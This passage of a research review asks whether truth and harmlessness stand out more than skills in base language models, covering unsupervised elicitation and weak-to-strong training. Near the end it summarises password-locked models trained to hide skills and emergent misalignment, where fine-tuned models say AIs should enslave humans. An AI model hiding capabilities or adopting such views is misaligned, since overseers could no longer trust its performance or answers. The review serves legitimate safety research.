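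The labels are also easy to predict if all four statements are called true. If the model gives each label a probability of 95%, the first term is about −10. Each of the two contradictions subtracts 2 points, because the sum counts each pair in both orders, so the total is about −14. This nonsensical labelling would get the highest score, so ICM also repairs contradictions directly whenever it adds a label.

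The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, fixes any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps every change that raises the score. At first it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape bad starting points, but it does so less often over time.

Wen and colleagues then trained the base model on these labels and compared it with one trained on reference labels. The zero-shot column shows roughly how well the base model did without examples.

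| Judgement | Base model | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer correct? | Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | Llama 3.1 70B | 65% | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

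The reference labels are the correct answers, except for the replies, where each training label came from one person and each test label from a majority of four. ICM beat the individual human labels on the replies, but that result reflects noise in those labels as much as it reflects the model.

Truth doesn't stand out from the other tasks. ICM closed about 97% of the gap between zero-shot and reference labels on TruthfulQA, 96% on maths solutions and 95% on the author's gender, and the maths result came from a smaller model. When Wen and colleagues used the 8B model for both TruthfulQA and maths, ICM nearly matched the reference labels on maths but fell moderately short of them on TruthfulQA. If anything, this is evidence against truth being easier to elicit than mathematical skill. However, TruthfulQA may be an unusually hard test of truth because it targets popular misconceptions.

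Harmlessness is harder to assess because the preference task combines it with helpfulness. If most pairs contain nothing harmful, a model could do well by picking the more helpful reply.

A larger experiment seems to show that safety traits are more salient than task capabilities. Wen and colleagues used the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. This assistant scored higher on chat and safety, but lower on maths and code, than one trained using human labels.

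But the comparison depends on both salience and the quality of the human labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that these labels were better for maths and code, where answers are clearer. So a gap in favour of safety could mean that people label safety less well. The instructions to the base model also mentioned harmlessness and honesty, but the model was never asked which reply had the better code.

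ICM did no better than chance on a task designed to defeat it. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. A labelled probe would almost certainly detect the word "sun", so the feature is decodable, but it doesn't stand out when a model compares the quality of poems.

### How much of the gain comes from the model's concepts?

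A base model may score badly at first because it doesn't recognise the format of the task. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving Llama 3.1 base models a few examples with random labels, which contain no information about which answers are right. These examples still closed 53 to 93% of the performance gap between zero-shot prompts and prompts with many correctly labelled examples.

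On the preference task, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. On maths solutions, random labels reached only about 61%, compared with 68% for correct ones. The smaller gap on the preference task may not mean that preferences are more salient than mathematical correctness, because even reference labels give only about 65% on that task, which leaves little to gain from better labels.

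Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule used the correct answers to decide which answers had to share a label. For a question about Europe's biggest city without a national government, the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg had to be labelled all true or all false. Once the model correctly labels one of them false, the rule supplies the correct labels for the other three. ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without the rule, so this leak probably doesn't explain most of the gain. But 90.9% still overstates how accurately the model labels answers unaided.

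They had trouble reproducing ICM. On the preference task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%, although they had confirmed the settings with the original team. A simpler method, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next and repairs contradictions between rounds, reliably closed 83 to 100% of the gap. The broader finding that base models can label these datasets without supervision therefore doesn't depend on ICM.

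### Coherence can recover opinions as well as truth

If labels can fit together without being true, the same search should recover opinions too. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict the views of groups such as Democrats, Republicans or the people of a given country. They gave the resulting examples to a chat model and tested it on new questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, examples labelled by ICM gave 81.9% accuracy on American political opinions and 71.7% on opinions from different countries, compared with 81.0% and 71.2% for examples with labels from the actual surveys.

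The labels' coherence mattered as well as their accuracy. When Mahbub and colleagues replaced the ICM labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones, both scores fell by roughly eight points. So ICM can recover a Republican's opinions or a Democrat's, depending on which group the prompt names. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' prediction that other people's beliefs would satisfy the same conditions as the truth.

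*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and shows that the most coherent set of behaviours has the shortest description under the pretrained model. On this theory, ICM favours whichever labelling is simplest for that model, so true labels have an advantage only if they are simpler for the model than the alternatives.

Moral judgements are a closer test of harm than the preference task. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on four base models. On everyday moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate in every model.

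The results depended strongly on the kind of judgement. In Llama 3.1 8B, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on recognising commonsense wrongs, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two situations was more pleasant. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, scoring 96% on the first task and 60% on the second. Judgements of obvious wrongs thus seem easier to elicit without labels than judgements that weigh consequences, which supports the earlier worry that blatant harm may be salient when subtle harm isn't.

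### Adding competing features

Most of these datasets have equal numbers of true and false examples and no strong competing feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used datasets without these advantages. They tested CCS, the direction of greatest variance, repeated prompting and several other methods, mainly on the base model Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained a probe on labelled comparisons of the sizes of numbers, an easy task, hoping it would transfer to harder ones.

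In the first test, the methods had to identify which of two maths solutions was correct. When the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random, most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered scores by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods' ability to identify correctness was thus fairly robust to superficial differences in style, but not to a cue about what an expert believes.

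Political statements were harder to label by truth. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that agreed more with the statement's political leaning than with its truth. Only some combinations of several high-variance directions avoided this. The other methods may have failed partly because the wording of a claim often reveals its politics, whereas an 8B model may not have learned whether the claim is true.

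In the test on news comments, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. This is some of the best evidence that a kind of harm is salient in a base model without labels. But toxicity often shows in individual rude words, and here it hid the feature the prompt asked for. An experimenter looking for privacy violations or fraud might have the same problem.

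Real safety data are also unbalanced, because when a danger is rare, nearly all examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained only on number comparisons reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, so that model had a usable signal that the unlabelled searches missed. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 in the 8B model.

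*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that performance was low even on balanced command data, partly because of competing features such as length. CCS did well on maths solutions even when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right.

They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give the opinions middling scores, but the methods were about as confident on opinions as on maths. Some separated maths from politics rather than true from false, and repeated prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

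### Most prominent among what?

These experiments show that truth is often prominent once researchers have removed most of the other features that could stand out. Contrast pairs cancel topic and style, balanced datasets ensure that both answers occur, and prompts specify the judgement to make. When another strong feature remains, unlabelled methods often find it instead of truth. This agrees with the plots by Azizian and colleagues, where task mattered more than correctness.

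The evidence for harm is weaker. Toxicity and obvious moral wrongs can be found without labels, but in Llorente-Saguer's study, the main axis of variation in harmless prompts barely detected harm. None of these searches covered refusal.

None of this work has directly compared the salience of a safety trait with that of a skill. A test could use replies that each contain a sum, varying harmfulness and the sum's correctness independently and matching vocabulary as closely as possible. The claim would have direct support if unlabelled methods consistently sorted the replies by harm, across base models and prompts that named neither feature. Without such a test, ICM's results on truth, maths and author gender give no reason to rank truth as the most salient.

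## Training on weak labels, and on few labels

Weak labels provide more guidance than a search without labels, but they are less reliable than the correct labels used to train most probes. A model trained on weak labels could learn the intended concept, but it could also learn to copy the labels' mistakes. If harm and truth are salient, the model should learn the concept and ignore many of the mistakes.

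### The founding experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment that Burns and colleagues ran in 2023. They split each dataset in two, trained a small base model on correct labels for one half, and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger base model, the student, on these weak labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

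The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR) in each setting.

| Setting | Task | PGR with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer yes or no, for instance whether an answer is right | Above 20% even across very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps |
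| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which of two replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on the language tasks but a smaller share in chess, where some students with a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

With unlimited data, a student trained to copy its supervisor should also copy the supervisor's mistakes, which would give a PGR of 0. The students did copy some mistakes, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to imitate. This supports the salience hypothesis, because the intended task seems to stand out more against the supervisor's errors in larger students. Alternatively, another network's errors may be hard to learn.

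Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks with a *confidence loss*, which encourages the student to trust its own judgement. The student's training target becomes

(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

If the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student's prediction leans towards true, the student's prediction is counted as 1. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student learns to classify the claim as true despite the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

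The method relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", because it sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes". Confidence losses gave negative results without this balancing, or when one class was much larger than the other, which is a problem for detecting rare dangers.

### Salience can change with training

Burns and colleagues also tested more directly whether salience explains these results. They first checked how easily prompting could get the models to do seven of the language tasks. On many of the tasks, giving the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. Weak labels in the prompt worked less well than correct ones, but for the largest student models they were competitive with plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Three of the seven tasks are moral judgements, but the published results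 are averages over all seven, so they don't show whether moral judgements needed fewer examples than the other tasks.

In the next experiment, the researchers tried to make a task more salient without using labels. Before training students on weak preference labels, they trained them to predict the text of the conversations, including the replies that people had ranked worst. This raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. PGR reached 30 to 40% when they also stopped training at the ideal point, which requires correct labels to identify. Like the experiment that added 4chan text to pretraining, this suggests that a concept's salience depends partly on how much relevant text the model has seen.

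Finally, they tested how well a linear probe on the last layer could do the tasks. With correct labels, a probe on the base model averaged 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model averaged 82%. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new probe on correct ones. This probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap, so training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model. A probe on an untouched base model may therefore understate what weak labels can elicit, because training on them can increase salience.

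EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the weak-label experiment with open models and got results less favourable to simple probes. It trained two kinds of probe on the strong model's activations using weak labels, and tuned both to favour features that were already prominent in those activations. On many datasets the probes did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels, though they occasionally did better. The probes should have worked more reliably if the right answers had been the most prominent feature in the activations.

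EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Many rounds of this might lead to whatever function is most salient to the model, even if it doesn't match the task. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. The first student may already have been close to the best performance the model's knowledge of these tasks allowed, in which case the result is not evidence against salience.

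### Sorting the tasks by trait

To compare safety traits with skills, we need results for each. The 22 language datasets can be grouped as follows:

| Kind of judgement | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Moral | Four parts of ETHICS: justice, duties, virtues and utilitarian judgements |
| Factual | SciQ, OpenBookQA |
| Reading comprehension | BoolQ, CosmosQA, DREAM, QuAIL, MultiRC |
| Everyday reasoning | HellaSwag, MC-TACO, PIQA, QuaRTz, Social IQa |
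| Grammar and meaning | ANLI, CoLA, PAWS, WiC |
| Sentiment | SST-2, Twitter Sentiment |

None of the datasets tests refusal, arithmetic or coding, and only the ETHICS datasets come close to testing for harm. The median PGR therefore mostly describes ordinary language skills. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their plots with random numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't use the plots to calculate PGR separately for moral, factual and other tasks.

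The poor chess results also don't show that skills are harder to elicit than safety traits. Most of the language tasks with better results test skills too, and finding one move among dozens is a different kind of problem from answering yes or no.

EleutherAI's replication used the 22 datasets, a second version of SciQ and two others. Qwen 1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, and PGR was above zero on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all had an AUROC above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. Three of these four were ETHICS datasets, so only one ETHICS dataset in the replication provides evidence about moral judgement.

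The perfect scores are also suspicious. The fourth dataset was OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 1.5 models on OpenBookQA, and even the 7-billion-parameter model scored below 85%. Their models had to give the answer rather than judge a proposed one, but a model that separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly should also be able to pick the right one. The versions that EleutherAI used may therefore contain a cue that gives away which answers are right.

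Zhou and colleagues come closer to comparing truth with skills, because their eight tasks include checking factual claims, school maths and planning. When the 0.5B model supervised larger ones on all eight tasks, the students recovered about 30% of the gap on average. Their scores on the other tasks barely changed when the maths labels were made worse or when maths was left out. This gives no sign that the tasks share one general sense of correctness, though each of the other tasks still had its own labels.

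Even a full set of PGR scores for each trait would not settle the comparison. In this invented example, the ceiling is the same for both tasks:

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging harm | 90% | 94% | 95% | 80% |
| Checking sums | 55% | 75% | 95% | 50% |

Harm has the higher PGR, but the student improved on its supervisor by only 4 points on harm, compared with 20 points on sums. The harm supervisor was already good, perhaps because the dataset was easy. In the original experiments, better supervisors tended to produce higher PGR. A fair comparison would need equal supervisor accuracy and equal ceilings on the two tasks.

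### Preference data and the weakest result

Reward modelling is the closest of the three original settings to how developers train assistants to be harmless and honest. It also had the lowest PGR, which counts against the claim that weak labels elicit safety traits especially easily.

A defender of the claim could reply that preferences mix many traits, as in the preference task used to test ICM. Suppose harm decides 5% of the comparisons, and weak labels close the whole gap on those but only 5% of it on the rest. If the gaps are equally large, overall PGR is

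0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 5% = 9.75%,

which is about what the experiment found. Harmlessness could be highly salient and still be invisible in the total. The reply makes the result weaker evidence against the claim, but it doesn't turn it into evidence for it.

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, object that human preferences are too noisy for accuracy on them to be a good measure. Random noise in the test labels can't explain the low PGR, however. If a share q of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

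q + (1 − 2q)a.

Random label noise shifts and shrinks the supervisor's, student's and ceiling's accuracies in the same way, so the ratio between the gaps, called performance gap recovered (PGR), stays the same. Noise that follows a pattern can change PGR. For example, if annotators favour long replies, a ceiling model trained on their labels can learn to do the same and gain accuracy without judging quality any better.

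### Weak labels for harmlessness

Tao and Li instead judged students by the replies the students wrote. They used HH-RLHF, a collection of paired replies in which people chose the more helpful and harmless one. OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, learned from part of the data and labelled the rest. Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters then trained on its labels. A separate reward model scored their replies about as high as those of students trained on human labels, or higher. When GPT-4 compared the two groups' replies to 100 prompts, it chose each group's about half the time.

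The weak labels agreed with the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs, so this looks like strong support for the hope that poor labels are enough. But a further experiment with a 1.3B student gives a different picture:

| Weak labels used for training | Agreement with people | Gain in reward score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 2.61 |
| Only those that matched the human choice | 100% | 2.56 |
| Only those that contradicted it | 0% | 1.79 |

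Labels that always contradicted people's choices still produced 69% of the full gain. Before learning from the comparisons, each student had trained on the replies that the weak model preferred. Either reply in a pair could teach it to answer like an assistant, and this may account for much of the gain.

Tao and Li point out that the weak model mostly disagreed with people about replies of similar quality, and that the reward model agreed with the weak model in 44.3% of disagreements. Many of the "errors" may therefore not have been errors, and the labels may have been better than 60.6% suggests. On either explanation, the experiment is little evidence of whether students can learn the right behavior despite bad labels. It also scores helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the same method worked for summaries of Reddit posts, so the result is not specific to safety.

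Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested harmlessness and helpfulness in base models, using a separate dataset for each. They trained each of 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B on 4,000 comparisons labelled by a model with about 1 billion parameters from the same family.

For both traits, students did poorly at the earliest checkpoints, then improved and levelled off. On helpfulness, Pythia failed to beat its supervisor for roughly the first 15 checkpoints, which cover only about 4,000 of 143,000 steps because the early checkpoints are close together. At around that point, the same model still failed to complete most of the facts in the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues. The student may therefore have beaten its supervisor soon afterwards by relying on something fairly simple, such as tone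 or relevance to the question.

Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes with correct labels and compared the probes' accuracy with the weakly supervised students' accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains, and the rank correlation between probe and student accuracy.

| Model and trait | R² with probe accuracy | Rank correlation | R² with text-prediction loss |
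|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

This is evidence that two of the measures of salience, probe accuracy and recovery from weak labels, tend to rise and fall together in base models. In three of the four cases, probe accuracy also predicted the students' accuracy better than the model's general skill at predicting text did. But probes and students both improve early in pretraining, so their accuracies would be somewhat correlated even if neither depended on the other.

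The table doesn't show that harmlessness is more salient than helpfulness, since a high correlation doesn't imply high accuracy. In OLMo, which of the two traits ranks higher depends on which correlation we use. The researchers leave mathematics and code to future work, so this otherwise well-suited experiment has no skill to compare with harmlessness.

In *Generalizing Trust: Weak-to-Strong Trustworthiness in Language Models*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested training on weak labels for three other safety-related traits: fairness, robustness and privacy. Fairness and robustness improved from supervisor to student when the researchers trained both models with extra terms for those properties, but privacy did not. These traits differ from recognising harm or telling the truth, but the result is a reason not to assume that weak labels elicit all safety traits.

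There is even less direct evidence about honesty. The fact-checking task in Zhou and colleagues' experiment tests how well a model judges claims, not whether it is honest.

### How pretraining could help a model see past bad labels

Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why pretraining matters. In their model, inputs vary most along a direction v, while the concept we want lies along a direction v\*. Pretraining amounts to finding v, and the student starts from there before training on weak labels.

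How close the student starts to the concept depends on two cosine similarities. One is ρ, between v and v\*. The other is β, between v and the direction that pretraining actually finds:

β = √[(αλ² − 1) / (αλ² + 1)],

where α is the number of pretraining examples per dimension and λ is the extra variance along v. With α = 4 and λ = 1, β is about 0.77. If ρ is 0.8, the student starts with a cosine similarity of about 0.62 to the concept. If ρ is 0.1, it starts at about 0.08, not much better than a random direction.

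Yao and colleagues prove that when a student is close enough to v\*, the pull towards the concept outweighs the supervisor's bias. If the student starts too far away, noise dominates its training. In their simulations, students that started with a similarity of 0.7 or more quickly beat the supervisor, while one that started at 0.1 never did. After long training, even the successful students drifted back towards the supervisor's level. This resembles the original experiment, where students often improved at first, then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

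The theory makes the salience hypothesis precise by defining salience as large variance, as Marks and Tegmark do. But it assumes that the concept lies near the main direction of variation, which is the point in question for harm in a real base model.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make a weaker assumption, that pretraining has narrowed a concept down to a small subspace in the strong model but not to a direction within it. They prove that training on weak labels can then find the direction in a number of steps that grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace. For s = 16, this gives 64 steps whether the full space has a thousand dimensions or a million, though the real number would be larger because this leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

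In this theory, training on weak labels also leaves the model's other features largely intact, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can erase features similar to the target. They differ partly because the weakly supervised student trains almost entirely on inputs from the relevant subspace.

The proof shows that a student model can learn a task efficiently from a weak supervisor while keeping its other abilities. It does not explain how the student can beat its supervisor at the task itself, because the guarantee can't bring the student's error below the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki tested this result only on synthetic data.

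Under both theories, a concept is easy to elicit if pretraining has prepared the model for it, and this could be as true of a skill like arithmetic as of harmfulness. To support the salience claim, researchers would have to measure the theories' conditions in real base models and find that safety traits meet them more often than skills do.

### When the labeller's mistakes follow a pattern

Burns and colleagues found that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. They made several sets of labels that were as accurate as a weak model's but had different errors. Students often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were random, but quickly learned to reproduce the mistakes when the wrong labels fell on the longest texts.

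The most extreme version added a sentence to every prompt giving the weak model's opinion and asking what the student thought. The student could then match the weak model's labels by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The unsupervised methods in the previous section had similar trouble with the opinions of Alice and the professor. An explicit opinion in the prompt could overcome whatever salience the correct answers had in these models.

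EleutherAI suggests thinking of salience as a prior, meaning a preference the model has for some explanations before it is trained on any labels. A simple calculation shows how strong the prior would have to be. The earlier labeller got 10% of statements wrong, all of them popular myths. Suppose the student compares two explanations of the labels, "true" and "widely believed", and gives each a 90% chance of matching any given label. Each myth the labeller marked as true then favours "widely believed" by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1.

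With 10 labels, including one myth, truth remains the more probable explanation if its prior odds exceed 9 to 1. With 1,000 labels, including 100 myths, the prior odds would have to exceed 9¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁹⁵ to 1. More labels make the problem worse because they give the student more evidence for the wrong explanation, which is one reason stopping early can help. Real networks don't follow this calculation exactly, but salience can still protect them from a patterned mistake only up to a point.

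*Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a related case, where a misleading cue gives the right answer for most examples and the wrong one for a minority. For harm, the minority might be dangerous requests in polite language. The paper proves that with enough weak labels, a student beats its supervisor if the minority makes up the same share of both models' training data. The advantage shrinks as the two shares diverge, and can disappear. A supervisor trained mostly on blatant harm might therefore be a poor source of labels for a student that trains on many subtle cases.

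Human mistakes may be especially easy for a base model to copy, because it learns to predict what people write, including their misconceptions and prejudices. It has had little reason to learn how a smaller network errs. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. The warning applies strongly to truth and harm, because a labeller's mistake about them may be a common belief.

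They also warn that the pretraining text may make elicitation artificially easy. Simple science questions like those in SciQ almost certainly appear online in some form with their answers, and so do moral judgements, since people often tell one another that something is cruel or unfair. Future models may know things about danger that no person has written down, and weak labels might not elicit that knowledge as easily.

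Burns and colleagues addressed part of this worry with an image experiment. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures for two stronger vision models that had learned without any labels. The stronger models reached 60.7% and 64.2%, with PGRs of 58% and 42%. Weak labels can therefore elicit categories that a model has never seen named, at least for everyday objects and animals.

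### A few hundred examples

The other half of the definition of salience concerns labels that are correct but few, rather than numerous and flawed like those discussed so far. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions, plus varying numbers of unsafe requests with safe replies. A few hundred safety examples, or about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer with little effect on their general abilities.

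The models already had some tendency to refuse before this training, since LLaMA 1 7B refused many harmful requests in the 2024 steering experiment. A few hundred examples may have been enough because they strengthened that tendency.

When trained on too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Some harm probes also flagged such requests. A few examples can therefore teach a model to refuse without teaching it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a request's wording may be its most salient feature.

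Skills can take just as few examples to elicit. *LIMO: Less Is More for Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 800 carefully chosen worked solutions were enough for Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct to solve more than half of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. This was a chat model with a great deal of mathematics in its earlier training, so the examples mostly brought out what it had already learned. But the salience hypothesis gives the same explanation for why safety training needs few examples.

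Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested elicitation more directly in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover them fully, and training on one hidden skill could also bring back others. They had hidden these skills artificially, which may make them easier to recover than skills a base model has never been asked to use. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that safety traits differ from task capabilities in needing few examples.

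### Training can find a general harmful character

Some fine-tuning experiments suggest that harmfulness is prominent in another sense, in that training on much narrower examples can make a model harmful more generally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. On a set of selected questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. A control model trained on similar code, which users had requested for a security class, did not change in this way, so the effect depended on the apparent ill intent towards the user and not just on the insecure code.

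*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) examines why a model learns such general behaviour from narrow training data. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on bad medical advice, and it became broadly misaligned. To make a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one for a given size of change to the model, and small random disturbances damaged it less.

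We would expect this if the model already had a prominent representation of a harmful character, because changing one general trait would then be easier than learning a rule that applies only to medicine. Betley and colleagues also saw broad misalignment after fine-tuning a base model on insecure code, so the effect doesn't require safety training.

The evidence is indirect, however. These models learned to behave harmfully, which is different from learning to recognise harm from flawed labels. The examples were also consistent, with nearly all showing the same bad behaviour. Without a matching experiment on skills, we don't know whether narrow training in arithmetic or coding would generalise as readily.

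If a harmful character is that easy for a model to find, weak labels carry another risk. A labeller who repeatedly approves insecure code by mistake might teach the model to behave harmfully outside programming too. Salience would help a student model ignore scattered mistakes, but it could also help the student generalise from consistent ones.
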